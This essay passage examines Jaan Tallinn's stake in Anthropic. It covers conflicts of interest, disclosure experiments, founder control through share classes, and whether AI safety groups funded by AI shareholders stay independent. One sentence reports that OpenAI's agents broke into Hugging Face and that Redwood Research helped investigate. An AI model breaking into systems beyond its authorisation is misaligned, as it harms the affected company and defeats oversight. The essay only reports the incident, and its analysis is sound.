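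Investors could also publish a general policy before they have a particular company in mind. It might say that they buy shares in AI companies they consider dangerous, that they will give the gains to safety work, and that nobody should treat their choices as advice. They could do this without revealing secrets or insulting any founder. In the table, the policy would move an investor from the second row to the third, and observers would put the chance that the investor trusts the company at 67% instead of 91%. Observers would still learn something from which companies the investor picks. To remove the rest of the signal, the investor would have to buy every frontier company in proportion to its size, as an index fund does, which means giving up any preference for the safer ones.

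When someone says they distrust a company and then invests $60 million in it, many people will give the investment more weight than the statement. That would be a mistake, since an investor who expects a profit is not making a sacrifice for the company. Investors should still expect people to make this mistake.

### Can refusing or selling send the opposite message?

Fossil fuel divestment campaigns try to use the same kind of inference against companies. Berk and van Binsbergen's estimates suggest that selling shares barely changes what a company pays for capital, so the campaigns have to work mostly through stigma. When a university or a church sells its oil shares and explains why, people may think worse of the industry. Graduates might then avoid working there, and politicians might find the industry easier to regulate.

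It is hard to tell how well stigmatizing a company through divestment works. Divestment campaigns usually run alongside lawsuits, protests, new regulations and changes in energy prices, any of which could explain a company's troubles. Universities may also sell when an industry is already unpopular, in which case the sale is partly a result of the stigma. And stigma could have done much more damage to Anthropic in 2021, when it had little except its people and its plans, than it does to a big oil company, which still has its wells and customers after losing some of its appeal to graduates. Similarly, an investor's name helped most with early-stage companies on AngelList.

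The people who declined to invest would have had to say so publicly and together to create that stigma. A statement signed by ten respected donors explaining why they had all turned Anthropic down would have been much harder to dismiss than one person's silence. But it might have been unfair to a new company that had not yet done anything wrong, and it would have pushed the founders towards investors who cared less about safety.

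Tallinn has largely given up the chance to send such a message by selling. His plan always required him to sell, so when he does, people will reasonably assume that he wants cash for donations. If he comes to think that Anthropic has become reckless, he will have to say so, because people will not be able to tell from the sale. Keeping the shares is not informative either until the lock-up ends. He should be free to sell all of them by November 2027. If he still holds most of his stake a few years later, people will have better reason than they do now to think that he wants to own Anthropic.

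## Can an investor still criticise or steer the company?

Tallinn's warnings about AI may matter as much as his donations, so owning Anthropic shares would do serious harm if it kept him quiet. He might stay quiet because a contract forbids criticism, because he fears losing money or access to the company's leaders, or because the shares bias him without his noticing.

### What could keep an investor quiet?

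The best-known contracts of this kind involve employees. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign even though he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. In July 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had barred former employees from criticising it. It said it had ended the practice and that people who had signed were free to raise safety concerns.

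No similar clause for Anthropic's investors has become public. But investors in private companies commonly agree to keep what they learn confidential, which can silence them almost as effectively, because a company can easily dismiss criticism without details. Tallinn would not tell Semafor what he and Dario Amodei discussed when Amodei was leaving OpenAI. He may have promised not to, or may just have thought it impolite, as Wei Dai did about Amodei's private document.

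Access matters most to investors who hope to influence the company. *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) describes a person who sat with Amodei at a dinner in 2023 while considering investing in Anthropic's Series D, and who recalled how frightened he looked when he talked about AI's risks. The story makes Amodei look sincere, but the investor would tell it only anonymously, for fear of harm to their business. Anthropic was in a fight with the US government when the investor spoke, so the investor may have been more afraid of the government than of Anthropic. Still, an investor who will only give praise anonymously is unlikely to criticise the company openly.

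Since the November 2026 listing, Anthropic can no longer prevent critics from buying its shares, but its executives can still stop talking to them.

Each 1% fall from the listing price costs Tallinn about $156 million. That loss would not change how he lives, but it equals about three years of grants at his 2024 rate. Promising to give everything away therefore does not remove the conflict of interest, because a donor who believes his grants reduce the risk of extinction has an unselfish reason to want the share price to stay high. He may find that reason harder to resist than greed.

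Some people have given up money to speak out. Employees usually earn their shares gradually (called vesting) and lose the unvested part if they leave. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 before his shares had vested. He warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade", according to ERR News. Coxon and Kokotajlo show that the prospect of losing money does not stop everyone from speaking out, but there is no way to count the people it has stopped.

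### What have experiments found about conflicts of interest?

Bias is harder for an investor to deal with than a contract or fear that he knows is holding him back, because he may not notice it. Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, cites research suggesting that conflicts of interest usually distort advice unintentionally, while most people think of them as deliberate corruption. People also tend to make exceptions for those they trust. Many patients accept that conflicts affect doctors in general, but few can imagine this of their own doctor.

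The usual remedy is disclosure, which should let listeners allow for the bias. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in an article also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. They had 146 students at Carnegie Mellon University act as advisors or estimators, as *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* reports. The six jars held between $10.01 and $27.06. Advisors could handle each jar, though not open it, for as long as they liked, and then suggested a value to an estimator who had less information. The experimenters paid estimators for accuracy and split the advisors into three groups:

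- Some advisors earned whatever their estimator earned, so they had no conflict.
- Some earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and the estimator did not know this.
- Some had the same incentive to push the guess up, and the estimator knew.

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) summarises results showing that advisors exaggerated more when the estimator knew about the conflict, and that estimators did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure therefore had the opposite of its intended effect, as advisors earned more and estimators earned less.

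There are two likely explanations. Some advisors exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice. Others feel that warning listeners frees them from the duty to be fair, which psychologists call moral licensing. In a follow-up study, participants judged misleading advice less unethical if the advisor had disclosed the conflict first. A smaller group of advisors instead toned down their advice, because they expected listeners to reject advice that was too obviously exaggerated.

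*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) repeated the test with the selling prices of houses in Pittsburgh. In a direct replication published in 2019, Sunita Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure makes people receiving advice less accurate, and said the original study had found little either. Loewenstein and colleagues, however, say in their summary that estimators in the house study earned less when they knew about the conflict of interest. The effect on advisors therefore looks better established than the harm to the people they advise.

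In another experiment, disclosing a conflict of interest made people more likely to follow bad advice. Participants chose between two dice with different prizes. One die had more than twice the expected value of the other, and about 92% of people preferred it in a pilot test. Some advisors would get a prize only if the participant picked the worse die. When these advisors recommended that die, 52% of participants complied if they did not know about the conflict, and 81% if the advisor had disclosed it. Participants who knew trusted the advice less, but felt awkward about refusing because it would look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when participants could choose in private or had time to think.

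These experiments involved small sums and strangers, and only the part about advisors carries over well to Tallinn. He could feel that he has done his duty by disclosing his shares, and then be less careful about whether they affect his opinion of Anthropic. A policymaker who hears him speak is under no pressure to do him a favour, though his openness might make listeners trust him more.

Disclosure seems to help most when people hear a conflicted adviser and an independent one together. Loewenstein and colleagues found that it worked only if listeners got both pieces of advice at the same time, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was biased. A journalist who quotes Tallinn on whether Anthropic is safer than OpenAI should therefore mention his shares and also quote someone who has no stake in either company.

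### Has Tallinn kept quiet?

Tallinn has kept warning about AI. In 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause, which the Future of Life Institute, his own non-profit, had organised. He told Semafor that "Plan A failed" and complained that people in the industry were worried in private but avoided any public step that would address the problem. He wanted governments to limit the computing power used to train new models. In 2025 he signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. In September 2026 he said in a statement that the world was racing to build a technology that could end humanity.

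If governments followed this advice, his shares would probably lose much of their value. This is good evidence that fear of losing money has not stopped him from supporting strict rules for the whole industry.

There is less evidence that Tallinn criticises Anthropic itself. His clearest criticism of it by name seems to be from the 2023 interview, in which he said that Anthropic was dealing with dangerous technology and added, "I'm not sure if they should be. I'm not sure if anyone should be." He also regretted Anthropic's absence from the pause letter. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, attributed that absence to a policy of not signing petitions. In the same interview, Tallinn praised Anthropic for holding back the first version of Claude and for "Constitutional AI", a method of training a model to follow written principles.

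Tallinn's September 2026 statement names no company and says that "we" are racing. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with him, was much more direct. Before the listing, Tegmark joined more than 80 people in calling Anthropic reckless, and told anyone considering the shares to think twice before risking the lives of their loved ones, according to UA.News' *Over 80 experts warn investors ahead of Anthropic IPO*. Tallinn is not among the signatories it names.

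This difference does not prove that Tallinn is keeping quiet because of his shares. He may think the race is the problem and that singling out one company, especially one he considers more careful than its rivals, would distract from it. He may also criticise Anthropic's leaders more harshly in private. But a biased investor would probably behave in much the same way, because he could keep attacking the race while finding good reasons to spare the company he has invested in.

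Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause, in February 2026, is a better test of whether an investor will still criticise the company than general warnings about AI are, because a shareholder might welcome the change while somebody afraid of AI had reason to object to it. Summaries by ERR News and ERR of a profile of Tallinn published that September include his fears about the race between labs, the rivalry between the US and China, and AI that improves itself, but no comment from him on Anthropic's decision.

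### Is a shareholder's criticism more believable?

Criticism is usually more convincing when it costs the speaker money. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is behaving recklessly. An independent critic speaks out 80% of the time if the company is reckless and 40% of the time if it is not. A shareholder is more reluctant, and speaks out 30% of the time if the company is reckless and 5% of the time if it is not.

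| What the observer hears | New estimate that the company is reckless |
|---|---|
| The independent critic speaks out | 67% |
| The shareholder speaks out | 86% |
| The independent critic says nothing | 25% |
| The shareholder says nothing | 42% |

With these invented numbers, the shareholder's criticism is stronger evidence than the independent critic's. But when the company is reckless, the shareholder says nothing 70% of the time. The public therefore gets a warning much less often than it would from the independent critic, and it learns little from the shareholder's silence.

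The advantage also depends on listeners knowing what is in the speaker's interest. Many people believe that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. To them, Tallinn's warnings may look like an attempt to raise the value of his shares. This suspicion fits general warnings better than specific ones. If he called on Anthropic to stop training its next model, hardly anyone would think he was promoting the company.

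A shareholder's criticism may work best inside the company. In an online discussion about whether safety-minded employees should own shares, one participant thought people would listen more to a colleague who could say that slowing down would hurt his wealth as much as theirs. The participant also thought anyone speaking to the public should be as free of conflicts of interest as possible.

### How have other people handled the conflict?

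Some people with ties to Anthropic have given up a position, moved their shares or publicly disclosed their interests. None of these steps removed every source of bias.

Luke Muehlhauser gave up his seat on Anthropic's board in 2024, saying it conflicted with his work at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which included policy advocacy. A director owes duties to the company and learns confidential information about it, so he cannot easily campaign for laws that would hurt it. Some people in the safety community thought he should have left Open Philanthropy instead, because it could have replaced him with someone of similar views, whereas a board seat at Anthropic was hard to get. Others were troubled that serving on Anthropic's board would conflict with advocating strong regulation at all.

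Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic investment to a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it themselves. Moskovitz has since said that Anthropic should slow down, which is consistent with his feeling freer to criticise it. But he may still care about how much the nonprofit can give away, which depends on Anthropic's share price. The couple would have removed more of the conflict of interest if the nonprofit had sold the shares, or if they had given up all say over its grants.

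Holden Karnofsky's conflict of interest came from his marriage to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He has disclosed that through her he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the holding listed for his wife in the prospectus includes options and share awards that belong to him.

Disclosure is hard to use because people who know about an adviser's conflict of interest still have to decide how much to discount the advice. If Remmelt Ellen is right that Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest, the advice came from the husband of one of the founders. Moskovitz presumably knew that. Karnofsky may have been biased, but he also knew the founders better than almost anybody else.

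The fullest public debate was about Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He wrote that the technology such companies are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose that risk. A critic asked why, given these views, he was willing to accept Anthropic shares, since he might lose a fortune if his own work suggested that training a model further was unsafe.

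Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing the shares would remove much of it. But he thought the sum was too large to turn down casually. He wanted to be able to donate, and he also wanted security, freedom in his later career and money for his family. He decided to accept the shares for now and keep reconsidering. He noted that a salary can bias people too, since someone who annoys the company may lose it.

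Another Anthropic employee said they could not remember ever thinking about their shares when arguing internally for things that would cost the company money. They thought a stable job, their social circle and the feeling of being in the know influenced them much more. Critics replied that people often fail to notice what influences them, as Cain's dissertation also suggests. The employee may still be right about which influences matter most. Some of those influences don't apply to an outside investor like Tallinn, although he has known Amodei since about 2011.

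Carlsmith also considered whether companies should pay safety staff entirely in cash. If their total pay stayed the same, this would remove the direct link between their judgement and the share price. If their total pay fell, more good researchers might choose to work on making models more capable instead.

Tallinn cannot sell his stake until the lock-up ends, but he could decide now how he will sell it. If he published a fixed schedule, or let an independent manager sell for him, people would have less reason to suspect him of timing his criticism to suit the market. He would still lose money if the price fell before a sale, but each sale would reduce his conflict of interest. He could also recuse himself from grant decisions that involve Anthropic's critics.

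### How much influence did Tallinn have?

At DeepMind, Tallinn was a director as well as an investor. A director votes on major decisions and sees information that other shareholders do not. But he had only one vote on the board, and his stake of about 1% would not normally have let him block a sale. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's management answered to a much larger corporation, and little that Tallinn might have achieved as a director could bind the new owner. The press reported that Google had agreed to create an AI ethics board as part of the deal, but Google never published the names of the board's members.

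At Anthropic, Tallinn tried to get influence through Muehlhauser, who joined the board as Tallinn had wanted. Tallinn had not taken a seat himself because of a conflict, but Muehlhauser turned out to have a similar one. When Muehlhauser resigned, Tallinn lost his representative. The seat did not pass to another investor's candidate, because Anthropic was already moving control of most board seats to its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

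The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and their job is to protect its public mission. In 2024 the plan was for the trust to choose three of the five directors by November. Shareholders would keep control of the other two seats, then held by Dario Amodei and Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. If the trustees share Tallinn's concerns, the trust could protect those concerns better than one sympathetic director could, but he has no right to choose the trustees.

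The safety researcher Paul Christiano was one of the first trustees and left in 2024. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four current trustees and one empty seat. The four are Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. They have a lot of experience, but none of them is mainly an AI safety researcher.

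FTX could not have steered Anthropic by voting, because its $500 million bought non-voting shares. Much larger investors accepted similar terms. Allocations, a company that sells services to private investors, cites 2025 court disclosures indicating that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic with no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings.

### Who controls Anthropic after the listing?

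Anthropic now has five classes of shares. Four of them determine most of who profits and who decides:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
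| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

The founders decide by majority how to vote the single Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so any four of them can outvote every other shareholder. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) also stresses that the public cannot outvote the founders. Each founder has about 1.6% more of the votes through Class A shares, which brings the seven founders' total to roughly 61%.

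Tallinn's 188 million shares would give him about 1.3% of the votes if they are all Class A. They could matter if the founders failed to agree, because the Class F share would then split its votes in the same proportion as the public's Class A shares. With seven founders voting yes or no, this should be rare unless someone abstains. Founder control ends only once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days.

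The founders can also give away their wealth and keep control. Lichtenberg reports that each could donate 98% of their shares and keep a say over the Class F vote. Dario Amodei can vote about 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, because the funds gave him proxies they cannot withdraw. The shares Anthropic uses to match its employees' gifts are Class N, so charities that receive them get money but practically no votes. Even if safety groups end up owning a lot of Anthropic, they will have very little power over it.

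Anthropic defends this arrangement as protection for its mission. In its prospectus, it calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns that their decisions may conflict with shareholders' financial interests. If the founders put safety first, the arrangement could stop other investors from pushing them to cut corners. But it would also leave Tallinn unable to correct them by vote if they became reckless.

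### What did investors do under pressure?

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense in early 2026 tested how investors would use their influence. The company refused to drop limits on the military's use of Claude, including those on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which threatened to stop military contractors from using its products.

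Mathews spoke to six investors and found them divided. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected Anthropic's position but was disappointed that the dispute was public, and said the US had to be realistic about its adversaries. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it turned out to be bad for business.

The largest investors mostly worked in private. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up at a meeting with the defence secretary, according to Semafor. Jassy also met Amodei, and two venture firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, contacted other investors to look for a solution. The contract was worth only about $200 million, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, but investors had much more to lose if the label scared off other customers.

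AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists an August 2026 court judgment that the label was unlawful retaliation. In November, UA.News still described a legal dispute over the limits on military use. There is no public sign that investors made Anthropic give way.

So most investors cannot be relied on to defend a safety policy that threatens their money, and the founders can resist those who don't. Both points are arguments for leaving the founders in control. They also show that six ordinary shareholders could have done little if Anthropic had been the side that wanted fewer limits. Amazon had more influence than any of them, despite having few votes, because Anthropic depends on it for computing power and sales.

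### Can responsible shareholders make a company safer?

*Exit versus Voice*, a 2022 paper by the economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, compares two ways for shareholders to change a harmful company. They can exit, by selling their shares or boycotting its products, or use their voice, by staying and voting for better conduct. The paper finds that if most shareholders care at least a little about other people, voice leads to the best result for society and exit does not. If most are purely selfish, exit works better than voice, but neither generally produces the best result.

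A shareholder can have reason to vote for a costly safety measure even if she cares only slightly about other people. Suppose the measure would cost the company $1 billion and prevent $3 billion of harm to other people. A shareholder with 1% of the company would lose $10 million, while everyone else, including the other shareholders, would gain about $2 billion overall. If her vote decides the matter, she should support the measure as long as she values a dollar for other people at more than half a cent for herself. If she sells her shares instead, the buyer gets her vote.

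Several of the model's conditions do not hold at Anthropic. Most shareholders could care about safety and still lose every vote, because the founders have 50.1% of the votes. The result therefore depends on whether at least four founders care enough about safety. Each founder owned about 240 million shares before the listing, worth around $20 billion at the listing price, so a safety measure that cut the company's value by 10% would cost each of them about $2 billion. Their pledge to give away 80% reduces each founder's personal loss to about $400 million, but they would also have less to donate.

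The model also assumes that voters know how much harm a decision prevents, which the founders and their critics disagree about. A founder who accepts Anthropic's argument that pausing alone achieves little might care deeply about other people and still vote against a pause. Giving more votes to people like Tallinn would help only if they judge the danger better than the founders do.

### Does an easily replaced investor have any leverage?

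Tallinn's defence of his investment weakens his case for having influence. If others would have funded Anthropic anyway, his threat to walk away should not have worried the founders much. Using the earlier illustrative figures, 10% additionality on $60 million means losing him would have cost Anthropic $6 million in funding, so it would have had little financial reason to accept a safety condition that cost more.

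His reputation may have given him additional leverage. In the example of the ten researchers whom safety-minded investors helped to recruit, the endorsement was worth up to $30 million to Anthropic, so the company might have accepted conditions costing up to $36 million to keep him. But an investor has this leverage only if his support helps the company, and that same help could make investing harmful.

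An investor can persuade a company without leverage in this sense. Amodei may listen to Tallinn because he respects him, and a good argument is just as good from someone with 1% of the shares. An investor on the board also has a vote, no matter how easily the company could have replaced their money. But respect does not require owning shares. Tallinn was already meeting Amodei regularly when Amodei worked at OpenAI, where Tallinn had no stake.

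Any leverage Moskovitz had over Anthropic was greatest before he invested. Afterwards he could not take his money back, and the most he could do was refuse to invest again. In 2021 he could have asked for written conditions, such as advance notice before Anthropic released a model more capable than its rivals', or an independent review of the model's safety. He reportedly relied on his impression from talks with Amodei that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. A contract clause would have been harder to reinterpret, though the founders might have refused to sign it.

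How much investors could have demanded depends on which account of 2021 is correct. If venture firms were ready to take Tallinn's place, he had little to bargain with. If 21 of 22 had said no, Anthropic badly needed its lead investor, and he may have had more leverage than at any time since. He has publicly described using his influence only once, to argue for a board member who left within a few years.

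## Do safety groups funded by AI shares stay free to criticise?

Tallinn's shares could also affect what other people say about Anthropic, because many of the groups that study or criticise AI companies depend on donors like him. Most of these groups' money has so far come from older fortunes. If Tallinn and Anthropic's founders and staff give away what they plan to, people who own part of Anthropic could soon pay for much of the independent scrutiny it gets.

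### How could a donor's shares affect recipients?

Donors can shape the field by choosing which projects to fund, even if no recipient changes its views. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. He argued for getting companies to do more "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down." Shareholders who agree with him would tend to fund model testing and alignment research ahead of campaigns to stop Anthropic. Even if they were sincere and each grant was good, the field would end up with more people helping Anthropic than opposing it.

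Applicants may also censor themselves. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong. Before Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, he wrote that its grantees could safely mix praise and criticism of Anthropic, but took a risk if they said the company was harmful or should stop. He said these rules were unstated, and groups that didn't pick up on them got less money. He admitted he was partly speculating, and he had a grievance because, he said, Lightcone could not get funding from Open Philanthropy. He also thought fear of bad publicity distorted Open Philanthropy's other choices more than its choices about Anthropic.

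TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that the field's whole budget could also come to rise and fall with AI companies' valuations. The nonprofit is Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Its grant came from Coefficient Giving, whose money still comes mostly from a Facebook fortune, but the next donors hold much of their wealth in Anthropic and OpenAI shares. If those shares fell by half and their owners cut their grants in proportion, a group that got 60% of its budget from them would lose 30% of its budget.

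Safety groups have only a tiny incentive to go easy on Anthropic to protect their donors' wealth. They have much more reason to worry about a donor's opinion. Suppose a group receives $2 million a year from a donor and publishes a critical report that lowers Anthropic's share price by 1%. If the donor then cut all his grants by 1%, the group would lose $20,000 a year. If the report annoyed him so much that he ended the grant, it would lose the full $2 million a year.

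### Who decides, and what can outsiders see?

Tallinn delegates much of his giving to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where a changing group of outside recommenders judges applications. Each recommender estimates how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant. Tallinn similarly estimates the value of letting each recommender direct more of his money. Software combines these estimates, and he can then adjust the amounts.

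Recommenders don't vote, so a few enthusiasts can fund a group that the others would not. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that the three recommenders in the fund's Freedom Track recommended about $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), while the six in the Main Track recommended $46,000. MIRI's president and its chief executive were both in the Main Track. A participant in an earlier round wrote that recommenders with a conflict of interest stay out of the discussion and cannot fund the group concerned, but that rule doesn't address Tallinn's own shares.

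| Channel | Who decides | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Recommenders, with final adjustments by Tallinn | Recipients, amounts and most recommenders' names, but not rejected applicants |
| Tallinn's other giving, about half of his total by his 2025 account | Tallinn | His own list of donations |
| Coefficient Giving | Its staff, within what Moskovitz, Tuna and other donors provide | Its grants, but not which nonprofit holds the couple's Anthropic stake |
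| Donor-advised funds | Usually the employee who donated the shares | Often the fund provider's grants, but not which donor chose them |

The Center for Emerging Risk Research, an early Anthropic investor now called Macroscopic Ventures, makes its own grants. There seems to be no public figure for its Anthropic stake and no public account of which grants the shares have paid for.

Donations made through donor-advised funds are the hardest to trace. KSL reports that Anthropic works with providers of such funds, including Daffy. If an employee gives anonymously, the charity can't flatter them, but the public also can't tell how much of the charity's budget comes from Anthropic's staff.

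The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict, because it owns part of OpenAI and has some control over it. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, the attorneys general of California and Delaware acknowledged concerns about conflicts of interest when they approved this structure in October 2025, and attached oversight conditions.

### Have Anthropic's critics received money?

PauseAI Global campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that the group receive $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, both early investors in Anthropic. If the campaign succeeded, Anthropic's shares would probably lose much of their value.

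Several other critics appear in the fund's records. The amounts below include matching pledges, which a group receives only if it raises money elsewhere. The 2024 figures come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Moskovitz's money appears only in 2026.

| Recipient | Why it is relevant | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global and PauseAI Deutschland | They campaign for a pause | None listed | None listed | $1,535,000 |
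| MIRI | It wants an international halt | $54,000 | $1,607,000 | None listed for its general work |
| Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund | The center published *The MisAnthropic Statement* | $2,767,000 | $1,061,000 | $492,000 |
| AI Safety Camp | Tallinn's critic Remmelt Ellen has helped run it | None listed | $200,000 | $255,000 |
| Encode | Nathan Calvin, who criticised Dario Amodei, has worked there | $50,000 | $516,000 | None listed |

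Tallinn has also let critics of Anthropic help distribute his money. Nate Soares was a recommender in 2025, and Zvi Mowshowitz was one in 2024 and 2025. Moskovitz's largest grant on the 2026 list, about $3 million, was for Habryka's Lightcone. This shows that Moskovitz will fund Lightcone through another channel, but it doesn't refute Habryka's complaint, which was about Open Philanthropy.

These grants disprove the strongest version of the worry, that donors who own Anthropic shares won't fund attacks on the company or campaigns to stop it. But such groups might still get more from a donor without shares. The five rows add up to about $2.9 million in 2024, $3.4 million in 2025 and $2.3 million in 2026, while the fund's total rose from about $20 million to $64 million. The five rows fell from roughly 14% of that total to 4% as Anthropic's value rose sharply.

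A biased donor could produce that pattern, but it also has more ordinary explanations. A group missing from the list may not have applied, or may have found money elsewhere. Most of the fall comes from the Center for AI Safety, whose 2024 and 2025 grants came well before its statement against Anthropic, so its next few grants will be a better test. The selection is also small and includes only some of Anthropic's critics.

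Critics have also complained about being refused funding. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests," according to Transformer. Her group also wrote on the fundraising site Manifund that "SFF main round did us dirty!", and no PauseAI organisation is on SFF's 2024 list. SFF's 2026 list includes PauseAI US's sister organisations but not PauseAI US. A donor who wanted to protect Anthropic would have little reason to fund one PauseAI organisation and refuse another, so doubts about PauseAI US itself may better explain the refusal.

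Transformer published Elmore's accusation and disclosed that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, which is a small piece of evidence that grantees stay free to criticise. But outsiders cannot count the articles and reports that other grantees decided not to write.

More fundamentally, Tallinn probably paid for these grants from other assets, so most recipients do not yet depend on his Anthropic shares.

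### What has research on sponsorship found?

Medicine has much better evidence on whether funding affects findings. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) examined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely than others to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. For example, if 50% of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

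Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. A sponsor can influence a study in ways those checks miss, such as comparing its drug with a weak alternative or not publishing a disappointing result. The review also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies. A careful reader of an AI safety report might therefore find no fault with its methods but miss bias in the choice of question or the summary of the findings.

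A donor like Tallinn has less control over research than a drug company, which often designs the study and owns the data. Nearly all the grants on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list are for general support, so the recipient chooses its own questions and doesn't need the donor's approval to publish. Tallinn also wants to reduce the danger these groups study, whereas a drug company mainly wants to sell the drug. The 27% is therefore a poor estimate of how much his money would bias a safety group's findings.

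Bias from shareholder funding could be harder to detect than bias from drug company funding. Lundh and colleagues could detect bias in company-funded studies because universities and governments had paid for enough other studies to compare. If owners of AI shares funded nearly all safety research, there would be few independent findings to check it against. A few large donors can also affect which safety groups exist at all, whereas a drug company usually pays for particular studies.

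### What could donors and recipients do about it?

A group with several funders can more easily survive losing one. Since 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund has made some of its grants as matching pledges, partly to make recipients more independent. About 87% of the $1.6 million it offered MIRI that year was conditional on gifts from others. To help other donors find the same groups, the fund also published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which lists what its recommenders would do with more money. With another $15 million, for example, they would have given about $1.2 million more to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

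But having two donors does not protect a group from a fall in the share price if both own the same shares. PauseAI Global has grants from two early Anthropic investors. If a group gets 40% of its budget from each of two such donors, and both halve their grants after a crash, the group loses 40% of its budget. It would lose 20% if one donor's wealth were in something unrelated. Matching pledges have the same weakness if Anthropic employees provide the gifts that Tallinn matches.

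A donor who sold their Anthropic shares early would protect the groups they fund from a crash in the share price. The donor would also have little money to lose if one of those groups damaged Anthropic, though personal loyalties would remain. Charities that receive Anthropic shares directly should sell them too, because keeping them would give the charities a financial stake in the company.

An endowment would give a recipient still more freedom, because the donor could not end its funding. At a payout of 5% a year, replacing PauseAI Global's $1.5 million grant would take an endowment of about $30 million. That is expensive for one group, but at the same rate Tallinn's $15.6 billion stake could in principle support $780 million a year, about 15 times his 2024 grants. The main drawback is that an endowment pays out slowly. If the next few years are decisive, a group should spend most of its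 money soon, and a large grant paid in advance would give it nearly the same independence. An endowed group that did poor work would also be hard to close.

Published conflict rules are cheaper, but few groups have them, and the existing ones have a gap. Transformer compared several groups:

- METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It says it is usually stricter than this in practice, and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality.
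- The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses money from frontier AI companies and their employees.
- Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from the companies.
- The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI have published no policy on donations from the companies' employees.

METR's and Tarbell's stated rules do not exclude donors who own shares in an AI company but don't work there. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended giving $807,000 of Tallinn's money to Tarbell and up to $2.2 million to METR, mostly as a matching pledge. Tarbell could not accept a donation from an Anthropic employee with $100,000 of shares, but it can accept one from Tallinn, whose shares are worth billions of dollars. A better rule would depend on how much AI stock a donor owns, and would limit how much of a group's budget can come from donors with AI stock in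 total.

Anthropic's own policy has a similar gap. It requires outside reviewers of its safety claims to have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky has noted that Anthropic's employees could be a major source of donations to the nonprofits most likely to do the reviewing.

### Should critics refuse the money?

The best argument against refusing shareholders' donations is that critics would have less money than the companies' allies. Groups that help Anthropic with its safety work would still take the donations, and industry lobbyists would still have the companies' budgets. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $772,000 from Tallinn for the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund. That is about two and a half times what the Action Fund spent on federal lobbying that year, but tiny compared with the industry's lobbying budget.

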